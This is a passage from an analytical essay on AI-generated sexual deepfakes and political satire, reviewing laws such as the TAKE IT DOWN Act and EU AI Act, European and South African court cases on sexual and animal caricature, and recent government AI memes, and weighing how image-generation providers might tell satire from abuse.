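The FTC began with the companies that sell the tools, writing in May to 12 nudification services that appeared to have no way for victims to request removal. It warned them of penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. Its chairman had also reminded 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, of their duties. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) asked the public to report any platform that missed the 48-hour deadline.

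None of these cases involves satire. Prosecutors have pursued a stalker, two men accused of posting deepfakes in bulk and a large pornographic archive, which is evidence against the idea that the government would prosecute cartoonists first. Critics worried mainly that platforms would quietly delete lawful posts when somebody complained, and we can't tell from prosecutions how often that happens.

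### Laws that reach the maker and the tool

The TAKE IT DOWN Act applies to users who publish sexual deepfakes and platforms that host them. It doesn't make it a crime to create a sexual deepfake or to sell a program that creates them, and it gives Venn no right to sue. She might sue under a 2022 federal law that lets victims of leaked intimate images claim damages, but whether that law covers forgeries is unsettled, according to NAAG's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*.

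The DEFIANCE Act, a separate bill, would give people in Venn's position a clear right to sue those who make or distribute a sexual deepfake of them. The Senate passed it in January 2026, but the House of Representatives also needed to approve it. The bill targets users rather than tools or hosts. It has no exemption for satire, but it covers only forgeries that look authentic, so it would not apply to a cartoonist's drawing.

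The law in England and Wales goes further against users than the US federal Act. Sharing a sexual deepfake without consent was already a crime there, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create one or to ask someone else to. Someone who generates a nude of Venn and shows it to nobody therefore commits an offence in England and Wales, but not under the federal Act. The offence covers only images that look like photographs or film. It doesn't mention satire, but defendants can argue that they had a reasonable excuse, as a satirist presumably would.

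Shultz and colleagues report that British hosts now also have a 48-hour deadline. In January 2026, the law firm Baker Botts described the government as moving to criminalise nudification apps.

The European Union has focused on the tools, and its AI Act now includes a ban on AI systems designed to make sexual or intimate images of people without their consent. Rochel reported in October that the ban would take effect on 2 December 2026. It hardly needs an exemption for satire, because a program built to undress people has almost no satirical use. How to treat a general image generator that can make both sexual images and satire is less obvious. Malaysia and Indonesia avoided that question in January by blocking Grok altogether, which also stopped people there from using it to draw harmless cartoons.

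Enforcing the European ban will be difficult. The 119 members of the European Parliament wrote that a ban protects nobody until someone enforces it, and they asked for clear rules and properly funded authorities. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover gateway pages and the misuse of open-weight models too. They also want duties for the app stores, payment companies and web hosts that the trade depends on. These duties seem a sensible priority, because a nudification service can quickly change its name but still needs a way to collect payment.

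EU law does much less about hosts. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on platforms, reserves its strongest duties for the largest platforms and search engines, while most of the sites in the audits are small and often based abroad. These smaller sites have to respond to complaints, but have no fixed deadline. A sexual deepfake also breaches the EU's data protection law, because it uses personal data without a lawful basis. But in practice the victim has to find the image, complain about each web address separately and hope that the anonymous operator can be traced.

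American states have tried to hold toolmakers liable, with mixed success. Ding and colleagues reviewed 63 state laws on intimate deepfakes and found that several punish the "creation" of these images without saying who counts as the creator. It could be the user who uploaded Venn's portrait, the company whose model generated the nude, or both. A company would have to wait for a court to decide whether it was liable.

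Minnesota passed a law against nudification technology itself. xAI sued on First Amendment grounds in July 2026, three days before the law was due to take effect. Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law immediately, mainly because the company had waited nearly three months to sue (Masnick and Gellis, Techdirt, 2026). He didn't decide whether the law is constitutional. Masnick (2026) condemns nudification apps but thinks the law is far too broad, partly because it isn't limited to images made without consent. Read that way, it would stop a woman from using such a tool on a photograph of herself, which the argument from consent gives no reason to forbid. But any narrower law would be hard to apply, because a company can't tell from an uploaded photograph whether the woman in it is the user.

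## Sexual mockery in cartoons, paintings and television

The argument from consent rules out a realistic nude of Clara Venn, but not the ink drawing of her in bed with the pipeline executive. An AI provider could avoid having to distinguish between such images by refusing every sexual image of a politician. That rule would be easy to apply, but it would also block a kind of picture that artists have long used to criticise politicians' conduct in office. Courts have disagreed about how far to protect these pictures.

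### Pigs in judges' robes

In the 1980s the German magazine *Konkret* printed Rainer Hachfeld's cartoons of Franz Josef Strauss, the premier of Bavaria. Hachfeld drew Strauss as a pig having sex with a pig in judge's robes. The obvious reading is that Bavaria's judges were too willing to please Strauss. Strauss took legal action, and Hachfeld drew more pig cartoons. In a letter printed with one of them, Hachfeld complained that he had to keep drawing them because the premier would not let him rest.

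After the lower courts disagreed, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled against the cartoonist in June 1987. According to the summary in *Constitutional Law*, a list of German cases from the University of Texas School of Law, the court held that freedom of art does not protect caricatures that attack "the core of personal honour".

The court agreed with Hachfeld that the drawings were art, refused to separate good art from bad, and acknowledged that caricaturists often turn people into animals to exaggerate a trait. But it objected to the depiction of sex. The judges considered sexual conduct part of the protected core of private life, and thought Hachfeld had used it to strip Strauss of his dignity as a human being. The German constitution begins by declaring human dignity inviolable, and the court does not weigh dignity against other rights, so the cartoons' political point could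 not justify them.

*Treatment of Hate Speech in German Constitutional Law* (2003) uses the case to illustrate vilification that has little or nothing to do with a political message. That seems wrong, because a pig in a judge's robes has a fairly clear political message. The ruling makes more sense if the court decided that the message didn't matter. In 1984 the same court had sided with a street theatre group that put Strauss on a float with prominent Nazis. Many politicians would find that comparison more damaging than the pigs, but it wasn't sexual.

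Less than nine months after the Strauss ruling, the US Supreme Court protected *Hustler*'s parody of Jerry Falwell, which was also sexual and made a much vaguer point.

### A painting that divided seven judges

In 1998 the Secession, a gallery in Vienna, held an exhibition about artistic freedom to mark the centenary of the artists' association that runs it. The Austrian painter Otto Mühl contributed *Apocalypse*, a 4.5 by 3.6 metre picture of more than thirty people in sexual positions. He painted the naked bodies crudely and gave them heads from enlarged newspaper photographs, some with black bars across the eyes. The figures included Mother Teresa, a cardinal, Mühl himself and several politicians from the right-wing Freedom Party, among them Walter Meischberger, a member of parliament.

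Meischberger sued ten days after a visitor had thrown red paint over the part of the painting that showed him. He argued that the picture debased him and made claims about his sex life. The gallery described it as an allegory of power and sexuality. The Freedom Party had often attacked Mühl's work, and the first Austrian court to hear the case thought he might be retaliating. On appeal, Meischberger won 20,000 schillings (about €1,450) and an order forbidding the gallery to show the painting again.

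The gallery took its complaint to the European Court of Human Rights, which decides whether states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Case of Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria* (2007), the judges ruled for the gallery by four votes to three. The majority reasoned that the bodies were too unrealistic for anyone to take the scene for a report on Meischberger's private life. They treated it as a caricature of him as a politician, and politicians have to tolerate more than private people do.

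The majority also relied on facts unrelated to satire. Meischberger was one of the less famous people in the painting, red paint already covered his body, and the ban had no limit in time or place. The case was decided by one vote, so the court might well have upheld the ban if the painting had been undamaged and had shown only Meischberger.

Judge Loucaides dissented because he found no message in the picture. He asked why Mühl had ridiculed Mother Teresa, and argued that an image isn't satirical if the observer can't detect any criticism in it, whatever the painter meant. His principle suits AI providers, who can see a picture but can't check its maker's intentions. But he applied it rather harshly, because the attack on the Freedom Party has meaning even if Mother Teresa's presence is gratuitous.

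Judges Spielmann and Jebens accepted that the painting could be satire but still voted against it. They cited the Strauss ruling and thought that using Meischberger's photograph without his consent was a problem in itself. They also quoted the legal scholar Eric Barendt, who had discussed a magazine that "uses a computerized image to portray [a celebrity] naked". Barendt thought that calling such an image a parody of an interview should make no difference, because it assaulted her dignity. His description, published in 2005, fits the nude of Venn very well. It fits Mühl's painting less well, since nobody could think the painted body was Meischberger's. The judges' point about consent also goes too far, because it would let politicians veto any collage that used a press photograph of them.

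### The councillor as a sow

In September 2008 Tiago Telo de Abreu, an opposition member of the municipal assembly in Elvas, Portugal, posted three cartoons by a local painter on his blog. They showed the mayor as a donkey, wearing a suit or, in one cartoon, a uniform, among naked pigs who ran the town hall. The painter drew the mayor's deputy, identified in the court papers as E.G., as a sow with bare breasts, lace stockings, a garter belt and high heels.

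E.G. complained to prosecutors. The Portuguese courts decided that the costume presented her as a prostitute or a promiscuous woman, and that drawing her beside the donkey implied an affair with the mayor. They convicted Telo de Abreu of aggravated defamation and fined him €1,800. They also fined the painter and the editor of the newspaper that had printed his work, and ordered the three men to pay E.G. €2,500 between them. The appeals court reasoned that if the men wanted to ridicule the mayor, they should have left her private life alone.

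In *Affaire Patrício Monteiro Telo de Abreu c. Portugal* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights decided unanimously that the conviction violated Monteiro Telo de Abreu's freedom of expression. It saw no hint of an affair in the cartoons, since the donkey and the sow never kissed or touched. The sow was naked, but so were all the other pigs. The text he had posted with the cartoons praised satire and criticised the town's leadership, without mentioning E.G. or her private life. He had also taken the cartoons down as soon as he heard about her complaint, and the court worried that criminal penalties would discourage other satirists.

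The judges conceded that the cartoons repeated "regrettable" stereotypes about women in power, and three of them wrote separately. Judge Motoc called the drawings symbolic violence, meaning images that deny women's competence as politicians. Judges Kucsko-Stadlmayer and Schukking pointed out that E.G. was the only person the painter had drawn in a sexist way. They thought this damaged her credibility and could put other women off politics, but that sexist drawings rarely justified a prosecution.

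These three judges' reading of the picture is better than the main judgment's. All the pigs were naked, but only the sow wore a garter belt. The painter portrayed everyone as greedy animals but added a second insult for the woman, with no apparent connection to how she did her job. Voorhoof (2022), in *European Court of Human Rights*, describes the judgment as walking the line between permissible satire and unlawful sexist hate speech.

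### Why the rulings differ

The German court decided the case on whether the pigs attacked Strauss's dignity. The Strasbourg court weighs reputation against free expression, so the rest of the painting or the text on a blog can change the result. It also judged the penalty, and three of its judges thought the sow sexist but still found a criminal conviction excessive.

The Strasbourg cases offer an AI provider limited guidance, because a provider that refuses to draw the sow doesn't fine anyone, and the user can still draw it by hand. The judgments are good evidence that these pictures have political value, but they don't oblige a company to make them.

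The Strasbourg court has also ruled against a sexual cartoon. Human Rights Action (2023) describes a 2011 case from Spain about a trade union newsletter with a drawing of workers performing oral sex on a company manager. The drawing was an obvious metaphor for servility, but the court held that the union could easily have made its criticism without an offensive cartoon. Unlike a politician, the manager didn't hold public office. The court's reasoning is a poor guide to political satire, because almost any cartoon could be replaced by a polite paragraph. Few people would remember Daumier's criticism that Louis-Philippe's government taxed the poor to reward its friends if he had made it only in writing.

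### Lady Justice and *The Spear*

Two South African disputes concerned Jacob Zuma. In 2008 he led the ruling African National Congress (ANC) and was fighting corruption charges, while his allies attacked the courts. The cartoonist Jonathan Shapiro, who signs his work Zapiro, drew four of those allies holding down Lady Justice while Zuma loosened his trousers. Shapiro was accusing them of preparing to violate judicial independence. The cartoon also reminded readers of Zuma's rape trial two years earlier, at which he was acquitted.

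Zuma sued for damage to his reputation and dignity but dropped the claim in October 2012, shortly before the trial, so no court decided whether the cartoon was lawful. An image filter that checks for nude politicians would not flag the cartoon, because Zuma is dressed and the woman isn't a real person. A filter that checks for sexual violence would probably block it.

By then Zuma was president and had also gone to court, in May 2012, over *The Spear*, a painting by Brett Murray that imitated Soviet posters of Lenin. Free Speech Debate's *Zuma and his spear* describes Zuma as fully clothed in the painting except for his exposed genitals. The Goodman Gallery in Johannesburg had hung it in an exhibition called "Hail to the Thief II", and the newspaper *City Press* had reproduced it. Viewers could take it as a comment on a liberation movement whose leader still posed as a revolutionary while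 indulging his own appetites.

Zuma complained that it portrayed him as "a philanderer, a womaniser and one with no respect", according to Index on Censorship. He sued both as president and as a private citizen, but on the first day in court his lawyer agreed that the office of president has no dignity of its own and dropped that part of the claim. The concession was sensible, because an office can't feel humiliated and a law protecting its dignity would mostly shield the president from criticism.

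The ANC's main objection was about race. It called the painting racist (Bauer, 2012, *Freedom vs dignity in art debate, 2012*) and a crude stereotype of African male sexuality. White colonists had long described Black men as ruled by their sexual urges and used the idea to justify controlling them. Murray is white, and on this argument his painting of a Black president with exposed genitals repeats that insult, whereas a picture of Lenin that was identical apart from the face would not.

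Murray's defenders could answer that Zuma was the most powerful man in the country and that his sex life was already a public controversy. The ANC also had an obvious interest in getting rid of a picture that mocked its leader. Neither point disproves the argument about race. Murray may have made a fair point about Zuma while also repeating a racist stereotype, and someone who didn't know South Africa's history could easily miss the stereotype.

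The painting's fate depended more on pressure than on law. ANC supporters marched on the gallery, and two men who claimed to be defending Zuma defaced the picture with paint. It later came down, according to Fox News' *South Africa review board OKs painting that showed genitals*. Zuma's case ended in a settlement rather than a judgment. In June, the country's Film and Publication Board gave the painting a rating that barred children under 16 from seeing it because of the nudity, according to SAnews' *Murray portrait given 16N rating* (2012). The gallery appealed, and in October a tribunal removed even that restriction, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Appeal tribunal declassifies ‘The Spear’* (2012).

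### South Park's naked president

These artists all worked by hand, though Mühl also used newspaper photographs. On 23 July 2025, the American cartoon series *South Park* broadcast a photorealistic deepfake of Donald Trump naked. *Fortune* (2025) reported that the episode mocked Trump for being quick to sue, and the show's parent company, Paramount, for settling quickly and cancelling *The Late Show*. The show's creators, Trey Parker and Matt Stone, had just signed a $1.5 billion deal with Paramount.

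For most of the episode, Trump appears as a photographed face on a cartoon body, much like the figures in *Apocalypse*. In one scene he begs Satan for sex. The deepfake comes at the end, after Trump has sued the town of South Park and the settlement requires the town to make messages in his favour. The first is a fake public service announcement in which he staggers through a desert, shedding his clothes, while a narrator praises him as a saviour. His penis has eyes and endorses the message. The nudity mocks Trump's vanity, and the announcement mocks companies that flatter him to avoid trouble. The White House replied that the show "hasn't been relevant for over 20 years", according to L'Orient Today's *White House lashes out at 'South Park' Trump parody* (2025).

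The TAKE IT DOWN Act had become law two months earlier. The video contains nudity, and Trump presumably didn't consent to it, so whether it could be criminal depends largely on whether a reasonable viewer could tell it from authentic footage. Anyone who watches the whole video can easily do so, because it shows a penis endorsing the message. The video also directed viewers to a website with the notice "This parody contains synthetic media", according to Animation Magazine. A prosecution of Parker and Stone would very probably fail.

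Techdirt's *Oh My God, TAKE IT DOWN Kills Parody* raises the harder problem of people sharing screenshots without the rest of the video. A still of a naked man in a desert may lack everything that made the scene absurd. Someone who posts it could therefore be sharing a forgery even though the original video wasn't one. Calling the broadcast a matter of public concern might not help that person, because the still shows only a naked body.

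Techdirt also feared that the White House would send takedown requests to social media companies. Platforms must now act on valid requests, and although one could reasonably refuse to remove the full video, a cautious company might delete it anyway. Greeno (2025), in *Take It Down or Take It Too Far?*, criticises the Act for ambiguous language and overly narrow exceptions. An exception for satire would help, but it would need to protect the complete work without automatically protecting every frame cut from it.

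An AI provider that banned all sexual likenesses would have refused to make either the video or the cartoon scene with Satan. Parker and Stone didn't need anyone's permission because they own a deepfake company, Deep Voodoo, but an amateur with the same idea would depend on the provider.

How much that amateur would lose depends on the rule. The video imitates political advertising, so its realism is part of the joke and a pencil drawing would be weaker. But a photorealistic Trump who kept his underpants on could stagger through the same desert to the same narration, and most of the attack on Paramount would survive. The scene with Satan needs the sexual element but works well as a cartoon. A provider could refuse photorealistic nudes of real people and still allow drawn sexual satire. This would occasionally block a good joke like this one, but that seems acceptable because the same tool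 would otherwise generate nudes of Venn for anyone who claimed to be writing a comedy.

### Telling sexual satire from sexual abuse

A drawing is usually less harmful than a photorealistic image, and the Strasbourg majority gave weight to how unrealistic Mühl's painted bodies were. But style can't show whether a picture is satire. The *South Park* video is photorealistic and clearly satirical, while a skilled illustrator could draw detailed pornography of Venn that had no point. Drawings can also degrade someone unfairly, as happened to E.G.

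One way to check whether sex is a metaphor or the whole content of a picture is to state the picture's claim without mentioning sex or anybody's body. Zapiro's cartoon becomes "Zuma and his allies are about to destroy the independence of the courts". The drawing of Venn in bed becomes "the minister is too close to the industry she regulates". With the nude, there is no claim left to state. Captioning it "Venn exposed!" and calling that a metaphor would not change the picture or its effect on her. The check works less well on ambiguous art. Of the seven judges who studied the arguments about *Apocalypse*, one still found no message in it.

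Even a clear metaphor can be gratuitous if it has no connection with what the politician did. Hachfeld's pigs were about Strauss's relations with the courts, and Zapiro's cartoon was about Zuma's. The conduct may itself be sexual, as with *The Spear*. If a minister campaigned for chastity while having affairs, a cartoonist could hardly leave sex out. However, a connection is easy to fake, for instance by adding a lobbyist to a sexual deepfake of Venn. The lack of a connection doesn't prove abuse either. If it did, the Falwell parody would have been much easier to condemn.

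The target's sex matters because sexual insults carry different meanings for men and women. The dissenters in the Austrian case mention a 1998 Italian ruling against a writer whose article included a cartoon implying that a woman senator had performed oral sex on Silvio Berlusconi. The cartoon suggested that a woman had got close to power through sex, as the Portuguese courts thought the sow did. Cartoonists seldom suggest this about men. Imagining a man in the same image can show whether the insult depends on the target's sex. A picture of a male minister in bed with a pipeline executive would mean much the same as one of Venn in bed with him, but a picture of a male councillor in a garter belt would not mean what the sow meant.

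Zuma is the counterexample, because changing his sex would reveal nothing about the ANC's complaint, while changing his race would. The comparison also misses some of the assumptions viewers bring to a picture. Even a fair drawing of Venn in bed may lead some of them to think she traded sex for the donations, so a careful cartoonist might put both figures in striped pyjamas and pile the money between them.

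Most of these artists also put their names to their work. A named author gives the person in the picture someone to hold responsible, which is valuable even when the picture turns out to be fair. Zuma knew whom to sue, and newspapers could ask Murray what he meant. Telo de Abreu hadn't drawn the cartoons, but he could still remove them when E.G. objected. But a name is poor evidence that a picture is satire. The *News of the World* published its faked pictures of two actors under its own name, and they still weren't political comment. The drawing of Louis-Philippe as a mason was satire even though it was unsigned.

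## Humiliation without sex: insult, dehumanisation and threat

A picture can humiliate Clara Venn without undressing her. It can insult her by expressing contempt, for instance by showing her as a clown or stuck by the hips in her own pipeline. It can dehumanise her, or a group she belongs to, by depicting people as vermin, animals or objects. It can threaten her by giving her reason to fear violence or by encouraging viewers to commit it.

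The rat picture could insult, dehumanise or threaten, depending on whether it shows one rat in a minister's suit, a swarm of rats in the dress of a religious minority, or a gunman waiting on Venn's doorstep.

Most democracies expect politicians to tolerate a lot of insult, but hardly anyone thinks they should have to tolerate threats. Dehumanising pictures are harder to classify because cartoonists have long drawn politicians as animals or objects, as Charles Philipon did when he drew King Louis-Philippe of France as a pear.

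### Is every animal cartoon dehumanising?

Psychologists separate dehumanisation from dislike because dehumanisation predicts hostility that dislike alone does not. In *The Ascent of Man*, Kteily, Bruneau and colleagues (2015) asked people to place various groups along the familiar drawing of an ape turning by stages into an upright human. On average, Americans placed Muslims lower than Americans. People who placed a group lower were more likely to support harsh policies against it, even after the researchers controlled for dislike of the group. This is a correlation, so it can't show that dehumanising a group makes people harsher towards it.

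In one experiment in *Not Yet Human* (Goff, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2008), researchers flashed photographs of faces too briefly for students to notice, then showed them blurred pictures of animals that gradually became clearer. Students shown Black faces recognised apes sooner than students shown white faces. In another experiment, the researchers flashed words associated with apes before showing a video of police beating a suspect. Students shown these words were more likely to think the beating justified, but only if they believed the suspect was Black. Other researchers have often failed to reproduce priming results of this kind, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

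Neither study tested a cartoon of a politician, so both are better evidence about pictures that attack a group than about a drawing of one minister as a snail.

In *Seven Challenges for the Dehumanization Hypothesis* (2021), the psychologist Harriet Over doubts that dehumanisation explains as much as people think. She points out that Nazi propaganda compared Jews to rats but also accused them of plotting and treachery, which rats can't do. If she is right, the danger comes less from the animal comparison than from portraying a group as disgusting or dangerous. An AI provider therefore shouldn't refuse every picture of a minister's head on an animal's body. Drawing Venn as a snail crawling towards a wind farm she promised nine years ago is a comment on her work, whereas the swarm of rats portrays a kind of person as an infestation.

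Pictures can carry the same message without showing people as animals. The Bulwark's *The Slop Doctrine* observes that no newspaper could photograph Haitian immigrants eating pets, because it never happened, but an image generator can fabricate the evidence. *The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous Spaces* (Gaba and De Cristofaro, 2025) examined 66 AI images linked to the anonymous forum 4chan. Nearly 29 per cent contained racist elements, the same share contained antisemitic ones, and about 10 per cent showed politicians in exaggerated or demeaning ways. The sample is tiny and comes from an extreme forum, but it suggests that a filter covering only politicians would miss much of the worst material there.

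### What politicians have posted

On 18 October 2025, President Trump posted an AI video of himself in a fighter jet, dumping brown sludge on people at a "No Kings" protest against him. House Speaker Mike Johnson defended it as satire and said Trump was "not calling for the murder of his political opponents", according to Axios' *Trump's AI memes testing limits between satire and misinformation* (2025). Fortune's *White House responds to Kenny Loggins’ demand it stop using ‘Danger Zone’* (2025) reported that the White House replied with a line from *Top Gun* after the singer Kenny Loggins objected to the video's use of his song "Danger Zone".

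The video insults the protesters. It isn't much of a threat, although Trump, who is shown in the cockpit, does command real jets. Its critical point is hard to find, because the sludge shows only what Trump thinks of people who march against him. Daumier's *Gargantua* also used excrement, but to show where the taxes of the poor went.

The sombrero videos have a clearer point. In the last two days of September, just before a government shutdown, Trump posted two AI videos of Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, in a sombrero and handlebar moustache, with mariachi music. Axios' *Why Trump and Republicans keep sharing videos of Democrats in sombreros* (2025) links them to a Republican claim that Democrats were shutting down the government to fund health care for undocumented immigrants, which Democratic leaders denied. Jeffries called the first video racist. Vice President JD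 Vance asked whether Jeffries was "a Mexican-American that is offended", Good Morning America reported. A White House spokesperson promised that the sombreros would continue until the government reopened.

Vance's question doesn't address the objection to the sombrero. Juan Proaño, who heads the League of United Latin American Citizens, told Axios that American cartoons have long used the sombrero to portray Mexicans as lazy, and that using it to demean a whole community is racist. The joke works only if viewers find it degrading to look Mexican, so it insults Mexicans whether or not Jeffries is one. But it doesn't present them as less than human, and it refers to a real policy dispute. The videos are best described as satire that insults an ethnic group in passing. The sombrero joke doesn't excuse one video's use of a fake voice to make Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, say that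 nobody likes Democrats anymore.

In February 2026, Trump's account posted a 62-second video about supposed fraud in the 2020 election. Near the end, it briefly showed the faces of Barack and Michelle Obama on the bodies of apes. *Trump's racist post about Obamas is deleted after backlash* (Barrow and Boak, 2026) reports that the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, first dismissed the criticism as "fake outrage". Hours later, after Republican senators had joined the criticism, the White House deleted the post and blamed a staffer. Trump refused to apologise and told reporters, "I didn't make a mistake" (WYSU, *Trump refuses to apologize after posting racist meme of the Obamas*, 2026).

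Showing the Obamas as apes repeated an old claim that Black people are less than human, and made no point about anything the Obamas had done. Barrow and Boak trace comparisons between Black people and apes back to the eighteenth century, when white writers used them to justify slavery. The best defence of the clip is that its original maker had turned many Democrats into animals, including Joe Biden, who is white, as a primate eating a banana. But the image of Biden doesn't carry that history, so it is an insult to him personally.

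Democrats post such images too. According to TheWrap's *Gavin Newsom Joins Trump AI Meme War*, Newsom's office released a deepfake of Vance presenting a programme called "A History of Couches", with a caption saying that tariffs had made his beloved couch more expensive. The couch alludes to an invented sexual story about Vance that spread online in 2024. Another video gave him a squeaky voice and cartoonish clothes. Soave (2025) saw nothing wrong with Newsom belittling Vance, but noted the irony that Newsom had signed California's laws against election deepfakes a year earlier. In CJR's view, he was contradicting the spirit of one of those laws. The videos insult one powerful man, and the mention of tariffs gives the couch joke at least a thin political point. In an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Hany Farid said he wouldn't be proud of Newsom's memes but considered them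 effective.

### The arrest of Frans Timmermans

The Dutch case is the most serious of the five, although its best-known image is the least crude. In July 2025, a Facebook page supporting far-right PVV leader Geert Wilders posted an AI picture of two policemen leading Frans Timmermans away in handcuffs. Timmermans led the rival GroenLinks-PvdA alliance. The newspaper *de Volkskrant* found that two PVV members of parliament, Maikel Boon and Patrick Crijns, had secretly run the page. The picture attracted more than 800 likes and at least ten death threats, according to DutchNews' *GroenLinks-PvdA reports PVV MPs over Timmermans AI threats* (2025). Other images on the page showed Timmermans stealing from white people to give to refugees.

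Timmermans's party went to the police. The page disappeared, and Wilders apologised but announced no action against the two men. Sixteen people complained to the parliament's integrity board, whose report (College van onderzoek integriteit Tweede Kamer, 2026) notes that Boon had denied any involvement with the page when another member asked him in a debate in December 2024. Boon also asked the board for the complainants' names to check that they existed, explaining that he could drive past their homes or ring the doorbell. The board refused. Drimble's *PVV-kamerlid weigert te praten over AI-plaatjes van Frans Timmermans* (2026) reported that the inquiry stalled because the board had no investigative powers and Boon answered none of its questions about the images.

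The picture of Frans Timmermans in handcuffs was a false accusation, but not itself a threat, because it didn't show him being attacked. Bart Schermer, a law professor quoted in Leiden University's *Spreading fake AI-generated images of Frans Timmermans is slander* (2025), thought that publishing it was slander, which carries a maximum sentence of two years. The threats were in the replies. Schermer didn't think administrators were automatically liable for these, but thought they were more likely to be liable if they saw the threats and deliberately left them up, or created an environment in which threats kept appearing.

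Those replies didn't exist when the picture was generated, but the image generator could still have refused to make a realistic picture of a politician under arrest for a crime he hadn't committed. It is therefore a mistake to look for threats only in pictures with guns. It is also a mistake to treat every picture of a politician's death as a threat, because the meaning depends on who made it and when. *Slopaganda Comes of Age* (Al Yafai, 2026) describes a pro-Iranian animation, made during the war with the United States, in which a Lego version of Trump ends up under a gravestone dated 1946–2026. In peacetime this would be a tasteless way to predict a politician's downfall, but it is much closer to a threat when it comes from supporters of a government at war with him.

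### "The memes will continue"

In January 2026, federal officials posted a photograph of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer. The White House then posted an altered version that showed her crying. When critics objected, the deputy communications director, Kaelan Dorr, replied that "the memes will continue".

Calling a picture a "meme" describes how it spreads but explains very little about what it does. The pears that Parisians chalked on walls were memes in this sense, and so was the clip of the Obamas. Leavitt defended that clip by explaining which internet meme it came from, which does little to address whether it was degrading.

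The defence is stronger when it means that nobody could take a picture literally. That is true of the sludge jet but not of Levy Armstrong's tears, which looked like part of a real photograph. David Rand, quoted in Fortune, found the purpose of this image "much more ambiguous" than that of the White House's earlier cartoons. Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant, said that people who spend a lot of time online would recognise the picture as a meme at once, but that their grandparents might not, and would ask about it because it looked real. He meant this as praise for the White House's social media team, but he was also conceding that some viewers would be confused.

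Michael Spikes, who studies media literacy at Northwestern University, objected on different grounds, arguing that a government has a responsibility to publish accurate information, so altered images from official accounts erode trust in everything else it publishes. Ramesh Srinivasan of UCLA worried that officials who post unlabelled fakes give others in power permission to do the same. Neither offered measurements, but Dutch data suggest that such posts are already routine in some places. When the University of Amsterdam (2026) tracked AI content in that year's local elections, 90 per cent of it had no label, and PVV candidates had posted 37 of the 46 items in the city of Lelystad.

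### Can a government be a satirist?

A government's picture can meet the definition of satire as long as it makes a critical point. The sombrero videos criticise the Democrats' position on health care, however unfairly. Campaigns also describe their imagery as satire. 404 Media reported that Bruce Blakeman defended an AI campaign video about Governor Kathy Hochul and Mayor Zohran Mamdani by appealing to a long American tradition of satire. New York requires a notice on manipulated political media but exempts satire and parody.

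But the case for protecting ridicule of the powerful doesn't cover a government that mocks a citizen. If Venn's ministry mocks a farmer, it can also send inspectors to his farm. Levy Armstrong faced the same imbalance of power when the government that had arrested her faked an image of her crying. Index on Censorship's *Memes* (2025) argues that the Trump administration's AI imagery often intimidates people, with consequences for free expression. This seems right for protesters and people under arrest, but is less convincing for Jeffries, who told Trump to say it to his face and could expect newspapers to print his answer.

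So government ridicule can be satire in the same sense, but it doesn't have the same claim to protection. A provider can't apply this distinction directly, because a White House staffer and a teenager can type the same prompt, but it can consider who the target is. If the provider treated Levy Armstrong as a private person, a rule against humiliating identifiable private people would have stopped the picture of her while still letting anyone mock Trump, Vance or Jeffries. A government refused an image under this rule could still make its views known through its press office.

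### Laws against insulting politicians

Banning insults to politicians altogether would be simpler, and several countries have tried it. In May 2025, Indonesian police arrested a student at the Bandung Institute of Technology who had posted an AI image of President Prabowo Subianto kissing his predecessor, Joko Widodo. She faced up to 12 years in prison under the country's law on electronic information. After an outcry, police released her within a week.

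Jokowi's son is Prabowo's vice-president, so the kiss is easy to read as a comment on an alliance between two powerful families. A famous mural in Berlin uses the same device, showing the Soviet and East German leaders kissing. A realistic version might mislead some viewers, but a label would have solved that problem better than detention.

A Turkish court had already convicted Vedat Şorli over a very similar joke, a cartoon he shared on Facebook in which Barack Obama kissed President Erdoğan, who was wearing a dress. Şorli spent about two months in custody and received a suspended sentence of more than 11 months for insulting the president. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this violated his freedom of expression and that Turkey should change the law. The law protected the president from insult more than other people, although democratic debate needs a president to be,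 if anything, less protected.

Germany's law is milder and has a better justification. Section 188 of its criminal code, which parliament widened in 2021, allows up to three years in prison for publicly insulting a politician because of their public role, if the insult could seriously hamper their work. The maximum for publicly insulting anyone else is two years. Supporters wanted to protect local politicians in particular, whom online abuse may drive out of office. But the best-known case concerned Robert Habeck, then the economy minister. In November 2024, police searched the home of a pensioner who had shared a picture that imitated a shampoo advertisement and called Habeck a professional idiot. Prosecutors later dropped that allegation, though they pursued the man over other posts. By then, the search had already shown other people that sharing a joke about a politician could lead the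 police to search their homes.

Thailand's law protects the royal family rather than politicians, but it shows how broadly courts can apply such rules. Insulting the king carries three to 15 years in prison for each offence. In 2023 a court decided that calendars with pictures of yellow rubber ducks, a protest symbol, mocked the king, and it sentenced a man to two years for selling them.

Dutch prosecutors took a better approach to a drawing that Wilders posted in August 2025. It joined half the face of a young blonde woman, captioned with his party's name, to half the face of a scowling older woman in a headscarf, captioned with Labour's. Fourteen Muslim organisations reported it to the police, according to DutchNews' *Wilders won’t be prosecuted for inflammatory social media posts* (2026). NL Times (2026) reported that the prosecutors decided people could interpret the drawing in several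 ways, including as a political message, and that its offensiveness did not determine whether it was criminal. The drawing is an ugly insult to Muslim women, and a provider could reasonably refuse to make it, but imprisoning people for it would need a stronger justification.

### Obeying every law at once

A provider that followed the strictest of these laws everywhere would have to refuse the kiss in Toronto as well as in Jakarta. It would also refuse Habeck's shampoo bottle, any mocking picture of Erdoğan, and most of Gillray's work, since images like his prince with a chamber pot are hard to defend as respectful. Recognising faces wouldn't be enough because, as the ducks show, a picture can mock a ruler without showing the ruler's face. The provider would also need to keep track of which fruit, toys and animals currently stood for which ruler.

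The obvious alternative is to apply each country's law only to users in that country. This keeps the puppet cartoon available to most people, but it removes satire in the countries where rulers punish it and makes the company complicit. A company with employees in Istanbul or Bangkok may have little choice, because the police can arrest its staff. It can still limit the damage by refusing only what the law clearly covers, telling users that the law is the reason, and publishing how often it refuses on those grounds. A user who sees only "this request violates our policies" will attribute the refusal to the company's own standards and won't learn that a law protecting the president was the reason.

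### One picture or four hundred

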